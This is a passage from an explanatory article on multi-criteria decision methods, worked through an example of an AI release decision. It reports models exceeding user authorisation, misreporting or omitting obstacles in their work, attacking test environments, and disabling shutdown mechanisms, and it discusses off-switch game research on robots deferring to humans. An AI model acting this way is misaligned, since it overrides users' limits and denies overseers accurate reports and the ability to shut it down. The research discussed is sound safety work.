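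Pairwise comparison does not require this. The analyst can choose a preference function that rises in proportion to the difference and reaches 1 at some threshold. With a threshold of 50 points, shutdown gets 0.22 for its lead on safety and reversibility, while C gets 0.3 for benefit, so C wins the comparison. With a threshold of 100, the net flows rank the outcomes in the same order as the weighted sum. An analyst who reports "the PROMETHEE ranking" without naming the preference functions leaves out the most important assumption.

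PROMETHEE is an *outranking method*, which builds a ranking from evidence that one alternative is at least as good as another. The Government Analysis Function notes that such methods give an order but no measure of total benefit to compare with costs. C's net flow is 0.10 higher than shutdown's, but this difference therefore does not measure how much better C is.

### The Analytic Hierarchy Process: shares of each criterion

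AHP can supply weights through pairwise comparisons of the criteria, and it also has its own method for scoring and ranking the outcomes. The decision-maker compares the outcomes in pairs on each criterion, using the same scale from 1 to 9. The analyst converts the answers into *local priorities*, which are shares that add up to 1 on each criterion. The analyst then multiplies each outcome's local priorities by the criteria's weights and adds the results to get its score.

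Comparing five outcomes in pairs takes ten comparisons on each of three criteria, and comparing the criteria themselves takes three more, so the decision-maker has to answer 33 questions. *Boosting the Learning for Ranking Patterns* (2026) recommends arranging criteria in several levels when there are more than nine. Comparing twelve criteria with one another takes 66 comparisons, but dividing them into three groups of four reduces this to 21, including the three comparisons between groups.

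Suppose the decision-maker's answers match the ratios of the scores in the running table. The safety scores add up to 330, so C's local priority for safety is 90/330 = 0.273. Its local priorities for benefit and reversibility are 60/230 = 0.261 and 70/250 = 0.280, and its overall priority is 0.5 × 0.273 + 0.3 × 0.261 + 0.2 × 0.280 = 0.271. The overall priorities of the other outcomes are 0.268 for A, 0.232 for E, 0.191 for D and 0.039 for B.

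These shares treat the scores as a ratio scale, but the running scores form only an interval scale. Zeros are also a problem because no number from 1 to 9 expresses how much safer shutdown is than an outcome with a safety score of 0. If the decision-maker answers 9, the most the scale allows, loss of control receives a ninth of shutdown's priority for safety. The order stays the same in this example, but the limit of 9 may make a catastrophe look closer to the other outcomes than anyone believes it is.

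### How far the methods disagree

| Method | C | A | E | D | B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 77 | 74 | 70 | 54 | 9 | C, A, E, D, B |
| TOPSIS | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.16 | C, A, E, D, B |
| AHP | 0.271 | 0.268 | 0.232 | 0.191 | 0.039 | C, A, E, D, B |
| VIKOR (lower is better) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 1 | C, A, D, E, B |
| PROMETHEE II (simplest function) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.25 | −0.85 | C, E, A, D, B |
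| Head-to-head wins by weight | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | E, C, A, D, B |

Five of the six rules put C first, and all six put B last. They disagree mainly about shutdown, which ranks anywhere from first to fourth. Its scores are the most uneven in the table, so its rank depends on whether a rule is based on how many criteria shutdown wins, how much it wins them by, or how badly it loses on benefit.

In a larger comparison published in the journal *Array*, Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) imagined a medical institution choosing among ten AI diagnostic tools, with simulated scores for accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They ranked the tools with a weighted sum, AHP, TOPSIS, VIKOR and PROMETHEE under four sets of weights, each representing a different context of use, and then varied the weights further. This design can separate the effects of changing the method and changing the weights. Because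 the tools are simulated, it cannot show which ranking would have served patients best.

The same design can be applied to the running example. All six rules rank the wide release first when the weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which favour benefit, and shutdown first when they are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, which favour safety and reversibility. For the top position in this table, the choice of weights matters more than the choice of method.

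Small changes in the weights can matter too. *HugSelect* checks whether its recommendations stay the same when the weights change by 20 per cent. In the weighted sum, C keeps its lead if only one weight changes by that much, but A overtakes C if the weight on benefit rises by 20 per cent and the weight on reversibility falls by 20 per cent.

### Rank reversal and the quarrel over AHP

In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published a criticism of AHP that started a long dispute. They showed that adding a copy of an alternative already in the table could also cause *rank reversal*, changing which alternative came first.

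This happens in the running example if the analyst enters shutdown twice. The second row adds 100 points to the safety and reversibility columns but nothing to the benefit column, so each point of safety or reversibility becomes a smaller share of its column, while a point of benefit counts as much as before. The wide release (A) therefore overtakes the staged rollout (C), with a priority of 0.235 against 0.223, even though there is no new information about either option.

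Belton and Gear proposed dividing each local priority by the largest one on that criterion instead of making the priorities add up to 1. Thomas Saaty, who had invented AHP, replied with Luis Vargas in 1984 that some reversals are legitimate, because the value of a thing can depend on how many others like it there are. A shopper may want a hat less after seeing a shelf full of identical ones. Saaty later added an *ideal mode* to AHP that uses Belton and Gear's division, and kept the original mode as an option. In the running example, the best score in every column is 100, so the ideal mode is the same as the weighted sum, and adding a second shutdown row changes nothing. Removing the best outcome on a criterion would still change that criterion's scale.

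Other methods have the same weakness. Suppose that the analyst deletes loss of control (B), keeps the weights, and applies each method again:

| Method | Order of the other four with B in the table | Order after deleting B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum on fixed scales | C, A, E, D | C, A, E, D |
| TOPSIS | C, A, E, D | A, C, E, D |
| AHP, original mode | C, A, E, D | A, C, E, D |
| VIKOR | C, A, D, E | C, E, A, D |
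| PROMETHEE II (simplest function) | C, E, A, D | E, C, A, D |
| Head-to-head wins by weight | E, C, A, D | E, C, A, D |

Removing the worst outcome changes the winner in three methods, but the new winner is not the same in all three. In AHP and VIKOR, the change comes from another form of the range error, in which the method adjusts its scales to the remaining rows but keeps the old weights. In AHP, an analyst could restore the original order by reducing the weight on benefit in proportion to the points the benefit column lost when B was removed.

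The TOPSIS ranking reverses for a different reason. With B in the table, the anti-ideal point has a safety score of 0, and both A and C get credit for being far above it. Without B, the lowest safety score is D's 60 and the lowest reversibility score is A's 20, so most of that credit disappears. A keeps more of its distance from the anti-ideal than C does because most of A's distance now comes from benefit, where shutdown's 0 is still the lowest score. In PROMETHEE, C loses its complete victory over B, while shutdown loses a smaller one.

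One way to repair TOPSIS is to set the ideal and anti-ideal points in advance. Costa and colleagues describe a version by de Farias Aires and Ferreira that bases the two points and the normalization on the limits of each scale instead of the scores in the table. With limits of 0 and 100, C gets 0.78, A 0.73 and E 0.64, whether or not the table includes B.

Costa and colleagues point out that people often don't know the limits of a scale. If a new alternative lies outside the limits, the analyst must discard it or move the limits, and moving them could bring back rank reversal. Very wide limits also distort comparisons, as when a grading scale runs from 0 to 100 but the actual grades run from 15 to 40. Their own version lets the decision-maker cap scores at a desired level and exclude unacceptable alternatives before normalizing. They demonstrate it only on three toy examples.

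### How often published examples fail

Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, measured how common such problems are. They wrote software for three tests that Wang and Triantaphyllou had proposed in 2008 and applied it to 27 worked examples from publications on 20 methods, including TOPSIS and VIKOR. Where a publication left out a step, they reconstructed it from the reported results.

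The tests work as follows:

1. *Worsening the losers.* The software makes each alternative except the winner slightly worse, one at a time and by random amounts, and checks whether the winner stays first. The size of the change depends on the gap to the next alternative in the ranking.
2. *Comparing in pairs.* The software applies the method separately to every pair of alternatives and looks for cycles, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.
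3. *Rebuilding the ranking.* The software puts the results for the pairs back together and checks whether they give the original order. A method that produces a cycle fails automatically, and so does one that changes the position of any alternative, even at the bottom.

TOPSIS can fail the first test in the running example. If shutdown's scores drop from 100 to 90 for safety and from 100 to 70 for reversibility, A overtakes C by 0.79 to 0.78. The ideal point's reversibility is now 70, so A's score of 20 is closer to the ideal. It is hard to see why a worse shutdown should make a wide release preferable to a staged rollout.

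Head-to-head comparison by weight can fail the second test. For example, suppose three criteria have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and three invented outcomes score (90, 60, 30), (60, 30, 90) and (30, 90, 60) on them. The first outcome beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each time on two criteria that together carry more than half the weight, so no outcome beats both of the others.

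In the audit, one of the 27 examples failed the first test (3.7 per cent), four failed the second (14.8 per cent) and 13 failed the third (48.1 per cent). Nine of those 13 had no cycles. Cabral and colleagues explain that many methods calculate their scales or reference points from all the alternatives, so comparing two alternatives on their own can give a different result.

TOPSIS behaves this way in the running table. Its pairwise results contain no cycle, but shutdown ranks above D in the full table and below D when the analyst compares only those two. In that comparison, D is the only option with any benefit, so its 40 points become the largest possible normalized value.

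These rates come from examples that the methods' inventors mostly chose to show the methods at their best. That makes the failures harder to dismiss as artificial, but 27 examples are too few and too far from a random sample to estimate how often real decisions would be affected. The third test also counts a swap of the last two alternatives as a failure, though many decision-makers would not mind such a swap. The first test is a better guide for someone who wants only a winner, but it never removes an alternative, and removing B changed three winners in the running example.

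Cabral and colleagues also examined a TOPSIS ranking of nine cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin stayed first under every change, but the three currencies below it formed a cycle in which BNB beat Litecoin, Litecoin beat Ether, and Ether beat BNB. The same cycle appeared with data from 7-day and 15-day windows, which the researchers take as a sign that TOPSIS itself causes it. But their procedure also calculated entropy weights from the data, so comparing two currencies would use different weights from comparing all nine, and the weights could have caused the cycle instead.

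### What disagreement counts against

In 1989 Triantaphyllou and Mann treated the choice of a method as a multi-criteria problem and used each of four methods to find the best of the four. No method ranked itself first. This is a problem if methods are instruments for measuring a correct ranking, a view that Cabral and colleagues call positivist and attribute to Wang and Triantaphyllou. On this view, a reliable method should not show rank reversals at all.

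José Figueira and Bernard Roy answered in 2009 that there is no true ranking for a method to find. They argued that instability reflects how poorly the data determine the order, especially when scores are only ordinal. A third approach is to avoid the dispute by defining stability formally and proving that a particular version of a method has it, as Yang did for TOPSIS in 2020.

Danielson is more critical of unusual formulas. He accepts that no method suits every decision, but wants the calculation to rest on established axioms and the analyst to deal with psychology and institutions separately. He also attributes much of the popularity of the leading methods to memorable names and an early start. For example, VIKOR dates from 1980 but became popular only after it received its present name in 1998. A later version of his ranking, *Widely Used Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods*, presents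 this explanation more cautiously, as a possibility consistent with the pattern. Either way, the number of papers that use TOPSIS is not a reason to trust its ranking of A and C.

Much of the disagreement in the running example is harmless because each method defines the best outcome differently. The weighted sum finds the outcome with the most value at the decision-maker's trade-off rates, TOPSIS finds the one nearest to an ideal, and the simplest form of PROMETHEE finds the one with the best record in head-to-head comparisons. The weights therefore mean different things too. In a weighted sum, a weight of 0.5 on safety is the value of moving safety from the bottom of its scale to the top. In a head-to-head comparison, it is the credit an outcome gets for being safer, even by one point. A decision-maker who chose 0.5 with the whole range in mind has not agreed to the second use, so using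 the same weights in every method does not apply the same preferences.

Averaging the rankings from several methods is a poor way to resolve their disagreement, because the average mixes answers to different questions and depends on how many similar methods the analyst included. It makes more sense to ask the decision-maker which question they meant. If they set the weights by comparing swings, the weights are rates of exchange between criteria, and the weighted sum is the rule that uses them as intended, provided that the criteria are preferentially independent.

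Rank reversal within one method is harder to excuse, because the ranking changes even though the question has not. Saaty's defence works for hats, whose owners may care how rare they are, but an outcome of an AI release does not lose value because the table lists another like it. Analysts also choose the number of rows partly for convenience. An analyst might sensibly split shutdown into two outcomes, one in which a competitor releases a similar system and one in which nobody does. If the two have nearly the same scores, AHP in its original mode would put the wide release ahead of the staged rollout, just because the analyst had described shutdown in more detail.

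## Minimum standards, vetoes and outcomes that cannot be compared

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, B (the wide release that ends in loss of control) comes last under every method in the running example. It can rank much higher if its benefit score and the weights both change. If B had brought the full 100 points of benefit before people lost control, a developer with weights of 0.3 for safety, 0.6 for benefit and 0.1 for reversibility would give B a total of 60 and shutdown (E) only 40. The formula would then rank a catastrophe above never releasing the system.

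People reject this ranking for several reasons. The gains go mostly to users and shareholders, while a loss of control also harms people who never used the system. People may also not accept the same rate of exchange for large changes as for small ones. Someone who would accept a few more minor incidents for a better service has not agreed to a catastrophe in return for a large enough benefit. And a developer who wants to release a system can usually find more benefits to count, each of which offsets a little more danger.

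A defender of the weighted sum can answer that the weights are wrong, not the formula. If safety has more than half the total weight, full benefit and full reversibility together cannot make up for a fall in safety from 100 to 0. Better weights would probably settle many such disputes. But the same weight applies to small differences in safety, so a weight high enough to rule out the worst trades also lets a minor improvement in safety outweigh a larger loss in benefit or reversibility. Some analysts therefore prefer to forbid certain trades outright.

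### Minimum levels

The simplest way to apply minimum standards is to exclude every outcome that falls below the minimum on any criterion and rank the rest by weighted sum. In the running example, a safety minimum of 85 leaves C, the staged rollout that works, with a safety score of 90, and shutdown, with 100. C ranks first, with a weighted total of 77 to shutdown's 70. A, the wide release that works, is excluded because its safety score is 80, although its total of 74 is higher than shutdown's.

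The result depends heavily on where the minimum is set. At 80, A returns to second place, and at 91 only shutdown is left. If the safety scores can be wrong by 10 points, A might pass a minimum of 85 and C might fail it. A minimum can also let a single point of safety outweigh every other criterion. With a minimum of 85, an outcome that scores 84 for safety and 100 on everything else is excluded, while one that scores 85 for safety and 0 on everything else stays in.

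A minimum safety score of 85 has no meaning until someone specifies how much harm it represents. On the scale that treats loss of control as a hundred times as harmful as a wide release that works, A scores 99 for safety and D, with twice A's harm, scores 98, so the same minimum would exclude only B. An analyst can avoid this by setting the minimum as an amount of harm, such as a number of serious injuries, and calculating the score from it.

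When several criteria have minimum levels, it is possible that no outcome meets them all. No outcome in the running table scores at least 85 for safety and at least 65 for benefit, so an analyst who sets those minimums needs a fallback. If the fallback is to withhold the system, shutdown has to be exempt from the minimum for benefit.

Removing B from the table does not prevent a wide release from ending in loss of control. A minimum standard for options would therefore have to limit the probability of a bad outcome or depend on something people can check before release.

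### Safety frameworks as threshold rules

AI developers have taken the second route. A safety framework is a developer's policy that links the dangerous capabilities of a model to the safeguards it needs. OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the framework's definition of a "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

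- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards, both during development and before release. As a decision rule, this amounts to:

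release is permissible only if capability < threshold, or safeguards ≥ the level required.

The rule as written is non-compensatory: it does not include benefits, so a model's usefulness cannot justify weaker safeguards. Applying it still takes a good deal of judgement, because OpenAI's test for release is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and people who care more about the benefits may more readily judge the same safeguards sufficient.

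OpenAI applied the rule to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. In August it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. It delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards before concluding, on 1 September, that the model had reached the threshold.

Crossing the threshold did not lead to a shutdown. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work, with a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, to come later. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI therefore combined two options that the running example treats as alternatives, with a fairly wide release for most of the model's abilities and a staged rollout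 for the most dangerous ones.

Benefits did affect how strict the limits were. OpenAI expected the new checks to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security work, and planned to relax them over time. So the rule first excluded releases without adequate safeguards, and OpenAI then weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the remaining releases.

A threshold rule also depends on which tests the developer uses. In an OpenAI simulation, models given very hard tasks could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But in its own simulations, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported. Both findings may be correct,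 since the tests differ, but a developer relying on only one of them would be misled about whether the new model is safer.

#### One model held back and the next one released

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on its predecessor in "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. But it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. The gain in persistence did not make up for these failures, just as a minimum standard does not let a gain on one criterion offset a shortfall on another.

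Jain also said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). This is consistent with a minimum standard if OpenAI weighed the trade-off when it set the standard and then held to it. It is also consistent with a weighted comparison that went against the model. Jain didn't give a number for the bar, so outsiders cannot easily tell which it was.

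OpenAI made the question harder on 17 November by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report for the release, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the report, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

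OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of inaccurate reporting. Doing worse on this criterion than GPT-6 Astra, the previous public model, was evidently not enough to block the release of GPT-6.2, so either the minimum is below Astra's level or improvements elsewhere made up for the decline. The release does not prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, because GPT-6.2 may still report more accurately than GPT-6.1 did, and leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action.

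OpenAI kept to the stricter pattern on cybersecurity. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that the company conceded the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

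#### Whether a minimum should depend on competitors

Suppose that, in the running example, a rival releases a similar system after the shutdown, lowering the outcome's safety score to 70. The shutdown then fails to meet the minimum of 85 that justified it. A developer could therefore add an exception so that the minimum applies only while no competitor has a comparable system.

The argument for such an exception is that a developer that holds back alone gives up the benefits without preventing the harm. One objection is that the minimum restrains no one if every developer has the same exception and believes its rivals are close behind. The developer would also have to judge for itself what counts as comparable, and it has a financial interest in the answer. A rival's release also does not make the developer's own release harmless, since a second unsafe system may add to the danger.

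### Vetoes in ELECTRE

A minimum level tests each outcome on its own. A *veto* tests how much worse one outcome is than another. It is a central part of ELECTRE, a family of outranking methods that Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s. Like PROMETHEE, ELECTRE compares outcomes in pairs. In its simplest form, outcome x outranks outcome y, meaning that there is enough reason to call x at least as good, if two conditions hold:

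1. The criteria on which x is at least as good as y have enough weight in total, say 0.6.
2. On no criterion is x worse than y by more than that criterion's veto threshold.

With the developer's weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the original scores and no vetoes, loss of control (B) outranks shutdown (E), because B scores 30 on benefit against E's 0 and benefit alone has a weight of 0.6. If safety has a veto threshold of 50 points, B cannot outrank E, however large its benefit, because B scores 100 points lower on safety.

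The veto blocks the unacceptable conclusion that loss of control outranks shutdown, but shutdown does not outrank loss of control either. It is better on safety and reversibility, which together have a weight of only 0.4. The two outcomes are therefore *incomparable*. Someone who is sure that shutdown is better would need different weights or another rule.

Vetoes can protect benefit as well as safety. With the original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and no vetoes, shutdown (E) outranks every other outcome. If the analyst sets a veto threshold of 50 points on benefit, shutdown no longer outranks the staged rollout that works (C), which scores 60 points higher on benefit, or the wide release that works (A), which scores 100 points higher. No outcome now outranks C or E, so the decision-maker has these two left to consider. The same two passed the safety minimum of 85, but here A is excluded because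 C still outranks it.

### Strict priority

*Lexicographic order* ranks outcomes by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. With safety first, the order is E, C, A, D, B. No two outcomes tie on safety, so benefit and reversibility have no effect on the ranking.

The first criterion therefore determines almost the whole ranking. The order is E, C, D, A, B if reversibility comes first, and A, C, D, B, E if benefit comes first. The second order puts loss of control above shutdown.

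Strict priority for safety prevents benefit from offsetting a catastrophe, but the usual objection is that it also prevents benefit from offsetting even a tiny loss of safety. An outcome that scores 99.9 for safety and 100 for both benefit and reversibility ranks below shutdown, even if the difference in safety is one minor incident a year and the benefit is a cure for a common disease. If its safety score rises to 100, the outcome jumps above shutdown. This jump violates the continuity condition in Debreu's theorem, so the theorem's additive formula does not apply.

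Few people would accept that conclusion about the cure. Supporters of priority can restrict it in three ways:

| Rule | Order |
|---|---|
| Strict priority for safety | E, C, A, D, B |
| Priority for safety up to 85, weighted sum above that | C, E, A, D, B |
| Priority between bands of 20 points, weighted sum within a band | C, A, E, D, B |
| Priority only for avoiding loss of control, weighted sum otherwise | C, A, E, D, B |

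A threshold of 85 removes the objection only for systems that are already safe enough, because a small safety gain below 85 still outweighs a large benefit. Coarse bands treat small differences in safety as ties. A, C and E all fall in the top band, so the other criteria decide among them. But a tiny gain that moves an outcome into a higher band still outweighs everything else.

Replacing fixed bands with a rule that ignores any difference of 15 points or less leads to a cycle. C and E differ by 10 points on safety, so benefit decides and C beats E. A and C also differ by 10, so A beats C on benefit. But A and E differ by 20, so safety decides and E beats A, which means no outcome comes first.

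Limiting priority to catastrophic harm is the most plausible of these rules, because it forbids the trade that people object to and little else. B stays last whatever the weights, even if its benefit rises to 100, and the other four outcomes keep their order from the weighted sum. But the rule needs a definition of catastrophe, which is hard to write. Saeri and colleagues' rubric, for example, distinguishes "severe" from "catastrophic" losses, and under this rule the choice between those two words would override all the benefits.

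### Leaving some pairs unranked

A person who cannot say whether a wide release that works (A) is better than shutdown (E) may think they are equally good, or may think that no common measure applies. Slightly improving one outcome distinguishes the two cases. If A and E were exactly equal, adding one point of benefit to E would make it better than A. Someone who still cannot choose between them regards them as incomparable.

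Dominance gives the most cautious ranking of this kind. An analyst can rank more pairs by using a few sets of weights and accepting only the comparisons on which they agree. Suppose that a regulator finds two views equally compelling, the developer's (0.3, 0.6 and 0.1) and that of the people who bear the risk (0.6, 0.1 and 0.3). Each outcome now has two totals:

| Outcome | Developer's weights | Risk-bearers' weights |
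|---|---|---|
| A: wide release that works | 86 | 64 |
| C: staged rollout that works | 70 | 81 |
| E: shutdown | 40 | 90 |
| D: staged rollout with a contained incident | 48 | 58 |
| B: wide release that ends in loss of control | 18 | 3 |

A and C beat D under both views, and everything beats B. The regulator can't rank A, C and E against one another.

A regulator can choose from an incomplete ranking in different ways. If the regulator keeps every outcome that no other outcome beats under both views, A, C and E remain. If it keeps only outcomes that are best under at least one view, A and E remain. The choice between these rules matters most for compromises such as C, which the second rule excludes even though it may be the only outcome both sides could accept.

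A decision-maker with an incomplete ranking who will swap any outcome for one that is not worse could give up A for E, and then E for a version of A that scores one point lower on every criterion. Neither swap looks like a mistake, but the final outcome is worse than the first under both views. They can avoid this by remembering which outcomes they have already given up. The default is a more persistent problem, because if nobody can rank release against shutdown, the option that takes effect without a decision tends to prevail. This gives whoever sets the default a great deal of influence.

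### An assistant whose human has several utilities

Defaults also matter in formal work on AI systems that act for a person. In the off-switch game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a human who may switch it off. The robot has a reason to defer as long as it is uncertain about what the human wants and expects the human to choose well.

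Suppose, for example, that a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being 10 points better for the human than the status quo and a 40 per cent chance of being 10 points worse. Acting at once has an expected gain of 2 points, and doing nothing gains 0. Deferring to a human who always chooses correctly has an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, because the human blocks the plan if it is bad. If the human chooses wrongly one time in ten, the expected gain from deferring is still 5. But if the robot is certain the plan is 10 points better, acting gains 10 and deferring to the same fallible human gains 9.

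In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon rebuild the off-switch game so that the robot learns the human's utility from examples of what the human prefers. They had developed this version in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). They ran 1,000 simulated games in which the human's answers contained random errors. A robot that made a single best estimate of the human's utility, with no measure of uncertainty, never deferred to the human.

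Their main addition is a human with several conflicting utilities. Developers often train language models by requiring people to choose between two answers, even if they find the two incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person in this position combines the utilities with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. The regulator above would prefer C to E if the developer's view had more than 3/13 of the weight (about 23 per cent), and E to C if it had less. If the weight fluctuates around that point, the regulator will give contradictory answers despite fully understanding both outcomes.

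The robot would interpret these contradictions as errors, which would give it less reason to defer to the human. If it were also certain about the human's utility, deferring would never be its best action. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue for allowing incomplete preferences, so that people can report that two alternatives are incomparable.

The robot's payoffs then become vectors, with one number for each of the human's utilities, and one action dominates another in much the same way as one outcome dominates another in a table. If the robot defers, the human accepts its plan only if the plan dominates the status quo, and otherwise keeps the status quo. Benavoli and colleagues reach these results:

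| Human | Robot | Deferring to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Certain of the human's utilities | No other action dominates it |
| Prone to error | Certain | Another action always dominates it |
| Rational | Uncertain | No other action dominates it |
| Prone to error | Uncertain | Depends on the case |

This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single utility, where deferring to a rational human is always optimal if the robot is uncertain. Suppose the status quo is shutdown, worth (40, 90) to the regulator, and the robot proposes a staged rollout worth (70, 81). Neither dominates the other, so the regulator would keep the shutdown. Deferring therefore yields (40, 90), while acting without permission yields (70, 81), and both options are undominated. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot stays undecided in such cases and takes no action. Keeping the human in charge depends largely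 on this extra rule.

The result for an uncertain robot also seems to require comparing the payoffs separately for each set of utilities the human might have. Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to change the two utilities by +10 and −2 or by −2 and +10. A rational human would keep the status quo in either case, so deferring gains nothing, while acting at once gains an average of 4 on each utility. A robot that compared these averages would act without asking, even though the human would have refused in either case.

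### Strict priority for a shutdown command

Benavoli and colleagues then apply strict priority to a narrower problem. They want a robot that never blocks a shutdown the human has ordered, never causes one the human has not ordered, and otherwise does its task well. They also assume that preferences about the shutdown command are independent of preferences about the task, so the robot's utility is the sum of one term for the command and one for the task.

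A sum can work if obeying the command earns a bonus γ larger than any possible difference in the value of the task. The bonus has to depend on what the human ordered, because a robot that always preferred to be on, or always off, would try to control the switch. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a robot could easily fail to learn this dependence from examples. If the examples omit the human's orders, the robot learns to prefer whichever state people preferred more often. They recommend building the bonus in and letting the robot learn only the value of the tasks.

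Under the *Archimedean property*, enough copies of a small gain exceed any finite one, so enough finished tasks can outweigh any finite bonus for obedience. If the bonus γ is 1,000 points and a finished task is worth 100, eleven tasks are enough to give disobedience the higher score. An infinite bonus does not help, because every obedient action would then have infinite value and the robot could not tell a good task from a bad one.

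To solve this problem, Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility, which compares outcomes by obedience first, and by task completion only if obedience is equal. They call it *non-Archimedean* because no number of finished tasks can outweigh one act of disobedience. They connect the problem with an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which language models including GPT-5 sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

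The usual objection to giving safety strict priority is that safety comes in degrees, so a tiny gain can outweigh a large benefit. This objection has less force for a shutdown command, which a robot either obeys or does not. Benavoli and colleagues add that the command is fairly clear and that people can prepare for its effects, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an aircraft's autopilot. The priority applies only to obeying the human, so it doesn't imply that shutdown should rank first in a table of outcomes. A person still has to decide when to give the command. Benavoli and colleagues assume that this person makes no errors in their preferences about it, and they leave for future work how to build such a utility into a real system.

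They are more cautious about giving the same priority to a rule such as "do not kill". Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that followed the rule literally might refuse to take the car to fetch coffee. Giving priority to avoiding catastrophe might similarly rule out releasing any AI that carries some risk of one, unless someone decides how small a probability is acceptable.

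## Why a ranking of outcomes needs probabilities before it can guide a choice

In the first ranking, A (the wide release that works) beats E (shutdown) by 74 to 70. A developer that chose a wide release for that reason would ignore the chance of B, the release that ends in loss of control.

### Expected utility and break-even probabilities

The usual way to compare options under risk is by *expected utility*. For each option j, the analyst multiplies the utility u of every outcome x by its probability under that option and adds the results:

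EU(j) = Σ pⱼ(x)u(x).

Suppose for now that the totals in the first ranking are utilities. Let p be the chance that the system is sound, meaning that it would work as intended in either kind of release. If it is sound, a wide release leads to A and a staged rollout to C. If it isn't, they lead to B and to D, the contained incident. Shutdown leads to E in both cases. The expected utilities are:

- wide release: 74p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 65p
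- staged rollout: 77p + 54(1 − p) = 54 + 23p
- shutdown: 70

| Chance that the system is sound | Wide release | Staged rollout | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 41.5 | 65.5 | 70 |
| 0.70 | 54.5 | 70.1 | 70 |
| 0.90 | 67.5 | 74.7 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 70 |

Wide release beats shutdown only if p is above 61/65, or about 0.94. Staged rollout beats shutdown only if p is above 16/23, or about 0.70. These thresholds are *break-even probabilities*. They make the analyst's job easier, because an analyst can often judge whether p is above 0.70 without knowing its exact value.

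Comparing staged rollout with wide release doesn't require probabilities. Staged rollout is better whether or not the system is sound, because C beats A and D beats B. Wide release is therefore never the best choice, even though it can lead to A, the second-best outcome in the table.

The weights determine how the choice depends on the probability, so two people who agree on the chance of failure can still disagree about release. With the developer's weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, shutdown is never best, and wide release beats staged rollout if p is above 0.65. With the risk-bearers' weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, shutdown is best whatever p is.

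A break-even probability is also a good check on the utilities. The largest chance of failure that makes a wide release worthwhile is

(u(A) − u(E))/(u(A) − u(B)) = (74 − 70)/(74 − 9) ≈ 6 per cent.

A decision-maker who accepts these utilities would therefore risk up to a 6 per cent chance of losing control of the system to gain 4 points over shutdown. Anyone who finds that risk unacceptable would need different utilities. Lowering the acceptable risk to 0.1 per cent while keeping A at 74 and E at 70 would require placing B 4,000 points below A. The 9 points that B gets for benefit matter little, since removing them raises the break-even probability only from 0.938 to 0.946.

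### Why values for certain outcomes cannot simply be averaged

The calculation above treated a value function, which only puts certain outcomes in order, as if it were a utility function. Any formula that rises whenever the total V rises would give the same order, but the averages would be different:

| Utility calculated from the total V | Wide release beats shutdown if p is above | Staged rollout beats shutdown if p is above |
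|---|---|---|
| V²/100 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| V | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| √V | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| −e^(−V/10) | 0.999 | 0.89 |

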